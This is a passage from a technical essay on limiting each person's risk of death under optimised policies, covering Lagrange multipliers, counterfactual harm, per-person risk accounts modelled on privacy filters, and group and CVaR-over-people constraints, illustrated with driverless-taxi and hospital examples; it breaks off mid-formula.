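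When people affect one another only through a shared resource, a weakly coupled Markov decision process makes the problem manageable. Each person has a decision process with its own states and rewards, and a common limit on resources links the processes. In the two-class example, the shared resource is the budget of ten expected deaths. Given a Lagrange multiplier λ for that budget, the Lagrangian splits into a separate problem for each person, which then needs only that person's μᵢ.

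In *Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints*, Zamir and Hou (2026) develop this for networks in which a controller can serve only a few users at a time and each user has their own limit, such as a cap on battery use. They first find the best μ for each user at every possible λ. Each user's score is then the highest λ at which serving that user is still worthwhile, and the controller serves the users with the highest scores. A score depends only on that user's situation and limit, so the operator doesn't have to recalculate everyone's score when somebody joins or leaves.

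Zamir and Hou prove that, under certain conditions, this method meets every individual limit and earns the highest possible reward as the numbers of users and service slots grow together. In simulations that began with four or six users and one slot, the smallest systems violated the limits slightly, and the violations shrank towards zero as the systems grew. A standard scoring method that ignored individual limits earned more reward but violated them badly. The limits apply to discounted long-run averages of quantities such as energy and frequency of service, which a controller can measure at every step, unlike a person's risk of death.

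If everyone is identical, the problem is simpler still. Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* that the planner then only has to track how many people are in each state. They also prove that a policy which treats people interchangeably can maximise the total and give everyone the same expected outcome. Under such a policy, each person's expected risk would equal the average, so an average budget set at L would enforce the per-person limit. The example needs both constraints because classes A and B are not identical.

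In many systems, one neural network serves everybody, so a change for one person may affect others. Training can still use separate multipliers, as in Hounie and colleagues' experiments, but someone who joins later has no multiplier. Whether the policy keeps her under the limit depends on how well it generalises from people like her. The violations in those experiments followed a similar pattern on new data, but the researchers did not prove a bound for new cases.

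Another approach is to have a second network calculate the multiplier from a description of the situation. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) did this for safety constraints on every state of a controlled system, where there are too many states to list. The drawback, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the network generalises when it updates, which amplifies the oscillations already common in training with multipliers. If the constraints applied to people instead of states, raising one person's multiplier would also raise it for people who resembled her, whether or not they were near the limit. Grouping people and limiting each group's average risk would be more stable but would allow risk to differ within a group.

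### When nobody can bring the risk under the limit

In the two-class example, cautious mode brings everyone's risk to zero, but real systems may have no such option. Suppose a hospital's automated treatment planner has 100 patients for whom even the safest plan carries a risk of 3 in 10,000, which is above the limit. No policy satisfies the constraints, and each update adds these patients' excess risk to their multipliers, which grow without bound.

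When no plan can meet a patient's limit, the multiplier keeps growing. This does little harm if each patient has a separate multiplier and a separate plan, since these patients already receive the safest plan available. If everybody shares one multiplier and one network, the growing penalty can outweigh the benefit to other patients. Endless growth can also have other causes. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* constructs a case in which a safe action exists but the learned cost model cannot recognise the unsafe one, so the multiplier grows forever and the policy never improves. An engineer who sees only the multiplier can't tell this case from a limit that no plan can meet.

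Limits can also conflict. When a car brakes hard for a pedestrian, it may expose its passenger to a collision from behind. Under an ordinary budget, doing nothing uses none of the budget, so it always helps the system stay within the limit. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) shows that more general constraints can favor opposite decisions, so violations may persist even when the multipliers are large.

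A common remedy is to cap the multipliers, as Zamir and Hou do for users whose limits are very tight. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) explains that a cap is equivalent to letting people exceed the limit for a fixed penalty per unit of excess. In the paper's example of fitting a curve to noisy data, the cap relaxes the constraint for a small fraction of the points and gives a better curve.

For a safety limit, the consequences can be much worse. If an engineer caps μ at 40,000 in the two-class example, each unit of excess risk in class B yields a net benefit of 100,000 − 40,000 = 60,000 units, compared with 50,000 for each unit of risk in class A. The optimiser therefore gives class B fast mode all year, which puts everyone in that class back at ten times the limit. A cap just above 50,000 would have enforced the limit exactly.

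Hounie and colleagues use a gentler relaxation, in which the penalty for an excess e is βe². The marginal penalty rises with the excess, so larger breaches are harder to justify. In the two-class example, a β of 250 million would put class B at twice the limit, and a β ten times higher would bring it within 10% of the limit. But this still relaxes the limit where doing so gains the most benefit, rather than only for people whom nobody can make safer. The hospital would do better to find the 100 patients in advance, set each one's limit at the lowest achievable risk, and leave everyone else's at L.

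If the hospital can't reduce the risk, HSE's framework would normally require it to stop. Stopping makes sense for a taxi service that has no safe way to carry a particular passenger, but it makes things worse for a patient who would be in greater danger without treatment. The hospital needs to know how her risk compares with and without treatment.

### Absolute risk and counterfactual harm

A limit on absolute risk compares a person's risk with a fixed number. Counterfactual harm compares her outcome with what would have happened to her under another action. Li and colleagues, whose example of four patients appeared earlier, say that an action harms someone if her outcome is strictly worse than it would have been under a baseline action. For people in situation x, the harm rate of action a against baseline a′ is

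Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x),

where Y(a) is the outcome that a person would have under action a.

Li and colleagues' method subtracts β times the harm rate from the expected outcome. In the four-patient example, the second round of surgery gains a quarter of a unit per patient over medication but has a harm rate of one half, so the method switches to medication in that round if β is above 0.5. Like λ, β has the same value for everyone. It penalizes harm but doesn't limit any one person's harm rate, so a large enough benefit can still outweigh a high harm rate for a few people.

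The two approaches agree when the baseline carries no risk. Anyone killed in fast mode would have survived in cautious mode, so the harm rate, counting only deaths, equals the individual risk. The approaches can differ in medicine, where the baseline treatment may also carry risk. Suppose a group of patients has a 3% risk of death with medication and a 2% risk with surgery. An absolute limit of 1 in 10,000 rules out both. Surgery is safer on average, but its harm rate relative to medication could be anywhere from zero to 2%. It would be zero if everyone who dies in surgery would also have died on medication, and 2% if they would all have survived on medication.

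No trial can show which is true, because no patient receives both treatments. Li and colleagues therefore assume a correlation between the two outcomes. They acknowledge that data cannot identify it, and recommend checking whether the conclusions change over a plausible range of correlations. An absolute limit needs no such assumption, because it depends only on how often people die under the policy in use.

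Avoiding counterfactual harm can also lead to more deaths. If the harm rate of surgery is 2% and the planner counts each death that surgery causes as two deaths, surgery scores 4% and medication scores 3%, so the planner chooses medication and ten more people die in every thousand. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) says more generally that when the outcome is death, more people will usually die under a counterfactual rule than under an "interventionist" one, which compares only the expected results of each action.

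Harm also depends on the baseline, and *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which defines a general measure of this kind, leaves that choice to the practitioner. Withholding a drug causes no harm compared with giving nothing, but may cause harm compared with giving the drug as usual. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) points out that comparing treatments in pairs does not always produce a ranking either. Suppose three equally common types of patient rank three treatments, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Choosing X over Y harms a third of patients, while choosing Y over X harms two-thirds, so X is preferable to Y. By the same reasoning, Y is preferable to Z, and Z to X.

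A simpler option for the hospital is to limit added risk, rᵢ(π) − rᵢ(baseline) ≤ L. This requires only the risk of death under each plan, and it would permit surgery for the patients whose risk falls from 3% to 2%. The limit still depends on the baseline, so a dangerous baseline makes it easy to meet. If the baseline were a reckless human driver, a slightly safer driverless taxi would meet the limit, however high its passenger's annual risk.

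## Counting one person's risk across episodes, services and a year

A per-person limit covers a whole year, but a system acts one episode at a time, usually without information on how many more episodes the same person will have. Suppose every taxi ride carries a 1 in a million risk of death. A passenger who takes 20 rides a year faces a risk of 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the public limit. A passenger who takes three rides a day, or 1,095 a year, faces a risk of about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times the limit, even though the system treats both passengers the same on every ride.

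The average risk of death per ride is 1 in a million for both occasional and frequent riders, so it doesn't show the difference in their yearly risk. If 990,000 people take 20 rides a year and 10,000 take three a day, we would expect about 31 deaths a year. The frequent riders are 1% of the customers but account for about 11 of those deaths. Risk concentrates on them because they ride more, even though no optimiser steers it toward them and everyone is equally vulnerable.

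### Dividing the annual limit

The simplest remedy is to choose the largest plausible number of episodes, n_max, and require every episode to satisfy

q ≤ L / n_max.

If the maximum is 1,095 rides a year, no ride may carry a risk above about 1 in 11 million. The operator needs no record of who rides, and nobody who stays within the maximum can exceed the annual limit. But a passenger who takes 20 rides a year can face a risk of at most 1.8 in a million, about a fifty-fifth of the annual limit.

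The rule is also too strict in the two-class example. One fast ride carries a risk of 1 in 2.5 million for someone in class A and 1 in 50,000 for someone in class B. Both exceed the ceiling of 1 in 11 million, so nobody could have a fast ride, although someone in class A who took 50 rides a year, all of them fast, would reach only a fifth of the annual limit. If the operator knew that nobody took more than 50 rides a year, it could raise the ceiling to 1 in 500,000. That would allow class A's fast rides but still exclude all of class B's, even though a person in class B could take five a year without exceeding the limit, because equal division doesn't let her use the allowance left over from her other rides.

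*CENTRY* (2026), a method for estimating and monitoring AI risk, includes a version of this rule. It splits an allowed failure probability δ evenly over three components of risk and T future steps, so each component gets δ/(3T) at each step. The paper recommends the even split when there is no good reason to favour one component or step, but notes that it "need not be efficient".

### Keeping a running account

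The alternative is to keep a total for each person. Let Aᵢ be the risk that the system has charged to person i so far this year, and F the risk that the safest available service would add over the rest of the year. Before each episode:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A risk model estimates ρ, the probability that this action will kill person i.
3. If Aᵢ + ρ + F ≤ L, the system carries out the action and adds ρ to Aᵢ.
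4. Otherwise it switches to a safe fallback, such as cautious mode, and adds the fallback's own risk.

If the estimates are correct, this enforces the limit however the policy and the passenger choose each ride in the light of earlier ones. The probability that she dies during the year equals the expected sum of the risks she faces along the way, and the account never lets that sum exceed L. (A calendar year leaves a gap, because she could use one full allowance in December and another in January. A rolling total over the past 12 months closes it.)

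Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method on simulated cars that sets a cost budget for an episode of T steps and subtracts each cost as the car incurs it. If R remains at step t, the car takes the policy's action only if its estimated cost is at most R/(T − t), an equal share of the remaining budget for each remaining step. A further factor lowers this threshold in dense or changing traffic. The total stays within budget if the cost estimates are accurate and a fallback action with a low enough cost is always available.

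Across four driving tasks, adding the filter to the policy reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. The experiment did not compare the filter with a fixed threshold, so it does not show how much better a running account is. The cost also measured closeness to other vehicles, because collisions were too rare to use.

An account of deaths cannot subtract cost as it occurs. A living passenger has incurred a cost of zero, so her budget would look untouched after any number of dangerous rides. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, address the general problem. They show that subtracting actual cost enforces a budget when nothing is random, but not when outcomes depend on chance. Their alternative uses V(s), the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve from situation s, and Q(s, a), the lowest achievable after first taking action a. Without discounting,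 a budget δ becomes

δ′ = V(s′) + δ − Q(s, a),

where s′ is the next situation. If z = δ − V(s) is the budget left over after unavoidable risk, the same rule is

z′ = z − [Q(s, a) − V(s)].

The charge is the extra expected risk of the chosen action over the safest one, and it does not depend on how the step turned out. In the two-class example, cautious mode carries no risk, so the charge is the risk of the fast ride. Brahmanage and Kumar give people who start in more dangerous situations a larger initial budget and keep only the average within the threshold. For a per-person limit, everyone has to start at L instead.

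The policy also needs the remaining balance as an input, because the best action for the same passenger on the same road depends on whether she has five fast rides left or none. The ordinary state omits this. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) therefore enlarges the state from s to (s, K), where K is the remaining "damage budget", and argues that the policy needs no other record of past damage. *Sauté RL* (2022) likewise adds the remaining budget to the state and finds that a policy can learn to act more carefully as the budget approaches zero. Since the starting budget is part of the initial state, one trained policy can work with different budgets. For an annual account, the state would also include the time left in the year.

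### Individual privacy accounts as a precedent

Researchers have worked out accounts of this kind in most detail for differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics with enough random noise to reveal little about any one person. Privacy loss measures how much the probabilities of the published results would change if that person's data were missing. It accumulates as analysts ask more questions. Standard accounting assigns everyone the worst-case loss for each analysis, which is too strict in the same way as dividing the annual limit by the largest number of rides.

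Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, track a separate total for each person instead. They measure loss by the Rényi divergence of order α, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the answer to question t is a sum of individual contributions plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², person i's charge is

ρₜ = α‖qₜ(xᵢ)‖² / (2σ²),

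where qₜ(xᵢ) is that person's contribution. When a platform counts how many users did something on a given day, anyone who did not do it contributes zero and pays nothing.

Before each analysis, the filter calculates each person's charge from the question and the answers already published. It includes only people whose total would stay within the budget B. It adds nothing to the totals of those it leaves out, and they may rejoin a later analysis if their charge for it is small enough. Everyone takes part in at least as many analyses as worst-case accounting would permit.

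Feldman and Zrnic prove that nobody's privacy loss exceeds B, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. They take the ratio of the probabilities of the published answers with and without person i's data, raise it to the power α, and multiply by e^(−(α−1)(ρ₁ + … + ρₜ)), where ρ₁, …, ρₜ are the charges to person i. The filter sets each charge before it draws the answer, and makes the charge large enough that the expected value of this product never rises above its starting value of 1. Since the charges add up to at most B, the expected value of the ratio raised to the power α is at most e^((α−1)B), which means the Rényi loss is at most B.

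Later work has made this accounting more precise. In *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela (2022) use a measure better suited to Gaussian noise, which in one example allows 495 training steps instead of 420 for the same guarantee. But more precise accounting can undermine the guarantee. In *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that a filter which combines the full privacy characteristics of every query can exceed its budget when the analyst chooses each query based on earlier answers. Simple totals like Feldman and Zrnic's remain valid, and probabilities of death are also counted as simple totals.

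*Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) shows how a running total of risk can fail if it counts only what has actually leaked. In the paper's example, each release exposes the data with a small probability and otherwise reveals nothing. A naive filter approves the next release whenever that probability is small and nothing has leaked, so it keeps approving releases until the data leak, which is certain to happen eventually. A taxi service would make the same mistake if it approved each ride with a 1 in a million risk of death on the grounds that the passenger had survived all the earlier ones.

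The analogy is weakest in how one obtains the amounts to add up. Whoever runs a privacy filter chooses the noise, and can therefore calculate the privacy loss or at least an upper bound on it. The probability that a ride will kill someone has to be estimated with a model of the world, which may be wrong. If the model estimates every risk at half its true value, a passenger's actual risk can reach twice the limit while her recorded total stays within it.

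*Distinguish or Homogenize* (2026), a paper on planning for systems with resources they cannot replenish, makes this error explicit. It bounds the true probability of failure by δᵣ + δ_c, where δᵣ bounds the risk under every model in a set of plausible ones and δ_c is the chance that the true model lies outside the set. With the usual 95% confidence, δ_c is 5%, which is 500 times the public limit of 1 in 10,000, so the bound can't show that a system meets the limit. To show that, the operator would need to be more than 99.99% confident that the set contains the true model.

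### When the allowance runs out

Leaving someone out of a statistical analysis stops her privacy loss and does her little harm, but a passenger who has used up her risk allowance still has to travel. At three rides a day and a risk of 1 in a million per ride, she would use up a yearly allowance of 1 in 10,000 after 100 rides, in early February, and have only the fallback for the rest of the year. If the fallback carries a risk of 1 in 20 million per ride, a full year of it adds up to 5.5 in 100,000, so the operator must set aside more than half her allowance from the start. The most frequent users lose the most service, and some of them may ride so often because they cannot drive.

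Koskela and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a model on hospital records. After the filter began dropping patients who had no budget left, privacy loss became more even across patient groups, but the model's accuracy gaps between groups widened. It became more accurate for the group it already served best and less accurate for others.

A person can also use up her allowance too early. Suppose a woman in class B takes 50 rides a year. Fast mode is worth 11 units on each of her five urgent rides and 1 unit on each of the other 45. If the account approves every request, her first five rides will use up her allowance, for a total benefit of 10 units on average. Saving the allowance for the urgent rides would give 55 units.

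Tomashevskiy's threshold would have the opposite fault here. The rider's equal share of the budget starts at 1 in 500,000 per ride and reaches 1 in 50,000, the risk of a fast ride, only when five rides remain. She would get no fast rides before late November, however urgent. A policy that uses both the remaining budget and the time left can do better by comparing the benefit of a fast ride now with the value of saving the budget for later. *BACC* (2026), which manages the capacity of computing services, lowers its risk tolerance before the remaining budget gets too small, but its estimates do not guarantee compliance.

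No policy can foresee every emergency, so the operator may also need a reserve or an exemption. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) exempts patients from its dose limits because, according to its *Dose limits*, the limits could make diagnosis or treatment less effective and do the patient more harm than good. It relies instead on justifying each procedure and optimising protection. A taxi service could similarly exempt journeys to hospital, but it would need some check on what counts as urgent, since an exemption that passengers can claim freely would remove the limit.

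### Several accounts and several operators

A passenger who opens a second account with the same company gets a second allowance. If she uses five companies, she could face five times the limit even though each company complies. As chairman of ICRP, Roger Clarke distinguished between source-related controls, which apply to one source of radiation, and individual-related limits, which cover a person's dose from all the sources under control.

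British employers of radiation workers already keep individual accounts of this second kind. *The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* require them to have an approved dosimetry service assess and record the significant doses of each "classified" worker. Classified workers who enter controlled areas run by other employers carry a passbook. According to HSE's *Radiation Passbook*, it should show the dose from each period of work before the worker leaves the site, or at agreed intervals during longer jobs. HSE guidance under earlier regulations let a worker take a valid passbook to a new employer. If someone works for several employers at once, those employers must all share dose information, according to the British Institute of Radiology (BIR).

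This works for a known workforce whose employers have a legal duty to cooperate. Taxi companies that did not share records could each take a fixed part of the limit, such as a fifth, but that is equal division again. A passenger who used only one company would get a fifth of the allowance she could safely have.

*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the weaknesses of a shared account in a proposed web standard that lets advertisers measure their results privately. The browser originally kept a separate privacy budget for each advertiser. The researchers prove that one advertiser can learn more than its own budget permits, even if none of them collude, because each advertiser's results can influence what data the others later collect. They therefore recommend a global budget that all advertisers draw on.

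Any website can draw on a global budget, so an attacker could register many domains and use up the budget in a single visit, leaving none for legitimate advertisers. Big Bird limits how much of the budget each site can help use up and how many sites a single user action can involve. In tests without an attack, the median error was 5.2% both with well-chosen quotas and without quotas, but quotas that were too tight raised it to 14%. The draft standard has adopted this design. Similarly, if taxi companies shared an account of each passenger's risk, one company could use up a passenger's allowance, through carelessness or to shut out its rivals, and a quota for each company would limit the damage.

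Any such account also requires personal data. Under *The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017*, a radiation passbook includes the worker's name, date of birth and gender, the date of the last medical review, and the cumulative dose for the year to date. A taxi account might have to record a passenger's journeys with every company, her age, and any frailty that makes a crash more dangerous for her.

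Keeping the account on her own device would reduce what companies learn. According to Feldman and Zrnic, each person can run their filter locally and stop responding when the budget runs out, because the decision depends on other people's data only through published results. They warn that the totals are sensitive. A passenger's phone could approve or refuse each proposed charge without revealing her total, but a refusal would still suggest to the company that she travels a lot, perhaps with its competitors. Keeping accounts on devices could also give someone with two phones two allowances.

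### People the system never identifies

Taxi companies do not keep a running total of the risk they impose on each pedestrian, and to do so they would have to recognise people in the street and track them across the city. A practical substitute is to total the risk for a hypothetical person with a stated pattern of exposure. The consultation draft of ICRP's planned 2005 recommendations likewise applies dose restrictions to "actual or representative individuals".

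A hypothetical pedestrian crosses one junction four times a day and takes ten seconds each time, so she is in the road for about 1/2,160 of the year. If a taxi passing in fast mode has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone who is crossing, each pass adds about 1 in 22 billion to her annual risk. The junction could then have about 5,900 fast passes a day before her risk reached the annual limit of 1 in 10,000. If her daily route included ten such junctions, each could have only about 590 fast passes a day, and any further cars would have to use cautious mode there.

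The city could run these accounts and record the risk from every company's cars in them, which would cover multiple operators without collecting anyone's personal data. A street trader who spends all day at the kerb, or a child who plays there, would need a separate account. Many residents will also be passengers. If the street accounts can use up to half of the annual limit, a resident's passenger account can use only the other half.

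## Limits for groups and for the worst-off fraction

The street account for a hypothetical pedestrian is a limit for a group, because everyone who crosses the junction in much the same way shares one estimate of risk. Designers also use groups for passengers and patients, because nobody can observe one person's risk of death. A woman who uses a taxi service for a year would very probably survive whether her risk was 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 1,000. But if the operator pools 30,000 people who resemble her, it can count the deaths, and at a risk of 1 in 1,000 there would be about 30 in a year.

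For a group g with N_g members and a limit of L_g, the constraint is

(1/N_g) Σ rᵢ ≤ L_g, summing over the members of g.

Equivalently, the group may have at most L_g × N_g expected deaths a year. The optimiser then needs one multiplier per group instead of one per person. The weight on a person's risk is the common multiplier λ plus the multipliers of all the groups she belongs to.

### The same problem inside a group

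A group's limit constrains only its average risk, so an optimiser can still concentrate the risk on some of its members. Suppose an engineer gives class B its own limit of 1 in 10,000, which allows one expected death a year. Fast mode is worth 190 units to 1,000 of its members and 90 units to the other 9,000, so the average is still 100. The optimiser gives the 1,000 fast mode all year and the 9,000 none. The mean risk in class B is then exactly 1 in 10,000, but 1,000 people face ten times that risk.

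*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI agents that rewrite their own prompts and code, states the general bound. If the mean over a population is at most δ, a subgroup that makes up a share w of it can still have a mean as high as δ/w. The 1,000 people are a tenth of class B, so their risk can be ten times the class limit, and the optimiser raises it to that level. In the original example, class B is a hundredth of the population and ends up at a hundred times the average budget.

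Setting limits for smaller groups reduces the damage, but the designer has to know how to define the groups. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) examine a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors look quite different when they divide patients by age and race together instead of by only one of them.

Limits applied to one attribute at a time, such as sex or age, can miss a breach completely. Suppose the limit is a mean risk of 1 in 10,000, and younger men, older men, younger women and older women each make up a quarter of the population. Younger men and older women face a risk of 2 in 10,000, and the others face none. Men, women, younger people and older people then each have a mean risk of 1 in 10,000, so all four groups meet the limit even though half the population faces twice that risk.

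### A game between a learner and a regulator

The obvious response is to constrain the combinations as well, but d overlapping ways of grouping people produce 2^d intersections. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, that is about a million groups, as many as there are people in the two-class example. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) shows how to train a policy under that many constraints without listing them.

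In this model, each situation includes a description of the people it concerns, and a group is any yes-or-no function of that description. A reward earned in a situation counts for every group the situation belongs to. V_g is the expected reward that group g collects in an episode. The aim is to maximise total reward while keeping V_g at or above some minimum m for every group.

The method treats this as a repeated game between two programs. The learner chooses policies, and the regulator chooses how much weight to put on each group, up to a fixed total C. In the simplest version, each round goes as follows:

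1. The learner adds the weighted group rewards to the ordinary reward and finds the best policy for the sum. This is a standard reinforcement learning problem with no constraints.
2. The regulator looks for the group that falls furthest below its minimum. It puts the full weight C on that group, or no weight anywhere if every group has enough.
3. Both programs carry their averages over all rounds into the next round, and each responds to the other's average.

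The result is a mixture of all the policies the learner chose along the way. The regulator needs only a routine that finds the worst-treated group, so it never goes through the groups one by one.

The versions with stronger guarantees add random noise to the regulator's running totals before it picks a group. Over many rounds, the regulator then does almost as well as the best fixed choice would have done. If the learner also responds almost optimally in each round, the two sides' average choices approach an equilibrium, where neither side could gain much by changing its choice.

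| Setting | What Eaton and colleagues prove |
|---|---|
| Few enough situations to list | A near-optimal mixture, in time that grows with the number of situations and the logarithm of the number of groups |
| Too many situations to list, groups defined by combining attributes with "and" | A near-optimal mixture, in time that grows with d and the logarithm of the number of groups |
| Too many situations to list, any groups | Convergence in the end, with no useful bound on how long it takes |

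The logarithm makes a million groups manageable, since the natural logarithm of a million is only about 14. But in large problems, the proofs rely on a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy in every round and a routine that reliably finds the worst-treated group. Reinforcement learning with neural networks does not guarantee either.

The guarantee also applies to the mixture, not to each policy in it. Eaton and colleagues warn that a single policy drawn from the mixture might violate the constraints badly. They propose taking the positive part of each group's shortfall, but only after averaging the shortfall over the mixture, and they note that this doesn't change which mixtures are acceptable. Protecting a group under every policy would require taking the positive part for each policy separately. Otherwise, an operator who draws one policy for the whole year would leave to chance which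 groups fall short that year.

The experiment is much narrower than the theory. An agent moves around a network of nodes, which form three groups according to how many connections they have. Each step earns a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with the best-connected nodes giving the most. Without constraints, the agent goes to a well-connected node and stays there. With a minimum average reward of 0.04 per step for each group, the simplest version of the method satisfied all three constraints within a few rounds. To satisfy them, the agent must spend two-fifths of its time in the group with the lowest reward and a fifth in the middle one, so its average reward can't exceed 0.20, a third less than it earns without constraints. Higher minimums reduced the total reward further and narrowed the differences between the groups' rewards until all three were equal. The three groups did not overlap, so the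 experiment did not test the method on the intersecting groups that motivate it.

To adapt this method to a safety limit, an engineer has to replace the minimum reward with a maximum number of expected deaths. The framework allows this, since it accepts a separate threshold for each group and any constraint linear in the mixture. Each threshold has to be proportional to the group's size, because V_g is a total, not a per-member average. In the experiment, the middle group had only one node, so the agent had to spend far more time there than at any other node. If every group had the same limit on expected deaths, the smallest group could have the highest risk per person.

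### Capping risk and equalising it

A group limit caps risk, whereas much research on fairness in machine learning tries to equalise outcomes. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), for example, requires the expected returns of any two groups to differ by no more than ε. The paper proves that, with high probability, its method never breaks this rule during training if it starts from a policy known to be fair. It also reports that an earlier method kept the gap small on one simulated task but let it grow on a closely related one. The rule limits only the difference between groups, so it permits any level of harm that all groups share.

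Equalising risk can also require harm. In the hospital described earlier, even the safest plan carries a risk of 3 in 10,000 for 100 patients. If the hospital treats another 900 patients at 1 in 10,000, it could equalise risk only by raising theirs to 3 in 10,000, because it can't make the 100 any safer. This would add 0.18 expected deaths a year and help nobody.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and argue that it can rarely be justified in practice. In cancer screening, it would mean deliberately missing more cancers in the group that the system serves better. Mittelstadt et al. instead propose "minimum rate constraints", which set an acceptable level of harm that the system must not exceed for any group. A limit of L_g on a group's mean risk is one such constraint.

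Maximising the reward of the worst-off group leaves every group at least as well off as equalising rewards would. If some policy gives every group the same reward v, a policy that maximises the smallest group reward must give the worst-off group, and therefore every group, at least v. Eaton and colleagues cite this as an advantage of their approach. But if risk were the only outcome that counted, the same principle would keep everyone in the two-class example in cautious mode. A ceiling on each group's risk lets the optimiser increase benefit once every group is safe enough.

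*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) surveys other definitions of fairness, including several that score the whole distribution of outcomes. Some of these also require efficiency, so that giving everyone nothing does not count as equal to giving everyone something. A plain measure of inequality misses that difference and does not show who is affected. *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) constructs four allocations with nearly the same scores on standard inequality indices. In some, many people are slightly off the mean, while in others a few people are far from it.

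Their alternative is a tolerance band around the mean, with a multiplier that penalises outcomes outside it. It identifies the people affected, but it counts being better off as a violation. If the band extended 50% either side of the mean, all 990,000 members of class A in the two-class example would fall outside it under the average-budget solution, because their risk is zero. Nguyen and colleagues accept that direction often matters and suggest measuring deviations above and below the mean separately.

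### The worst-off fraction of people

A designer who doesn't know which groups to protect can limit the mean risk of the worst-off people, whoever they are. CVaR over people at fraction α is the mean individual risk among the worst-off αN of the N people served. (CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure that comes from finance.) It can also be written as

CVaR_α = min over t of [ t + (1/(αN)) Σ max(0, rᵢ − t) ].

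The formula reaches its minimum when t is the lowest risk in the worst-off fraction. Its value is then t plus the average amount by which the risks in that fraction exceed t, which equals the fraction's mean risk.

If this figure is at most L, then every group with at least share α of the population has a mean risk of at most L. To prove it, take any group g with share w ≥ α, and any number t. Each person's risk is at most t + max(0, rᵢ − t), so averaging over the group gives

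mean risk in g ≤ t + (1/(wN)) Σ over g of max(0, rᵢ − t)

≤ t + (1/(αN)) Σ over everyone of max(0, rᵢ − t).

The second step holds because αN is no larger than wN and the extra terms in the sum can't be negative. The inequality is true for every t, including the t that minimizes the last line, where that line equals CVaR_α. The group's mean risk is therefore at most CVaR_α, which is at most L.

The proof doesn't depend on how a group is defined, so one constraint covers every large enough group, including those defined by any combination of attributes, even attributes nobody recorded. Cai and colleagues prove the same result for changes in an agent's performance across tasks. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) applies the idea to medical and social trials by calculating how small a subpopulation must be before a treatment that works on average might fail in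 it.

The condition on size matters a great deal in the two-class example.

| Fraction α | CVaR over people, average budget only | CVaR over people, per-person limit added |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 37,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 55,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

At 1%, the worst-off fraction under the average budget is exactly the 10,000 people in class B, so CVaR equals that class's risk. At 10%, the fraction also includes 90,000 people in class A who face no risk. Ten expected deaths among 100,000 people is 1 in 10,000, so the limit appears to be met. Adding this constraint to the average budget would not change the policy, and class B would still be at ten times the limit.

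Li and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest fraction at which the worst-case figure is still acceptable, which they call α*. Here α* is 10%, so groups smaller than a tenth of the population may be over the limit. To choose α in advance, they recommend considering the size of the smallest group one already wants to protect. In the warfarin data, the smallest group defined by race and an age of 50 or over made up 5% of patients.

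Even a well-chosen α allows risk to be concentrated within the worst-off fraction. If CVaR at α is at most L, then at most αN/k people can face k times the limit or more. With α at 1%, up to 1,000 people could be at ten times the limit. The optimiser could give about 900 members of class B fast mode all year and keep the others at about class A's risk without losing any benefit. As α shrinks until the worst-off fraction is a single person, CVaR over people becomes the highest individual risk, and the constraint becomes the per-person limit.

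Training for the worst-off fraction is easiest in simulation, where an engineer can run the same person thousands of times. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) trains agents to adapt to tasks they cannot identify in advance. It maximises the average return over the worst fraction of tasks, and samples difficult tasks more often to give the agent enough practice on them. If each person is treated as a task, the objective is a version of CVaR over people, with reward in place of risk.

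With real people, the operator sees deaths but not the rᵢ. Li and colleagues therefore first fit a model that predicts loss from each person's attributes, then use separate data to calculate the average loss for the worst-off fraction, correcting for errors in the model. Roughly, the correction replaces the predicted losses of the people ranked worst with their actual losses.

If the model ranks people badly, the operator measures the death rate of some other group with share α. By the proof above, that group's mean risk can't be higher than the true CVaR, so apart from random variation, the estimate will be too low. Leaving out attributes that the policy uses has the same effect, as it did for the assessor who knew only each person's age and district.

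### Why the usual risk measures miss concentration

CVaR is common in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, but researchers apply it to outcomes instead of people. In a typical version, *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply it to single steps, so that many good steps can't offset a few very bad ones.

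When the only cost is death, these measures can't distinguish risk that is spread evenly from risk that falls on a few. Pick one of the N people at random, and let X be 1 if the system kills her this year and 0 otherwise. Then

Pr(X = 1) = (1/N) Σ rᵢ = p,

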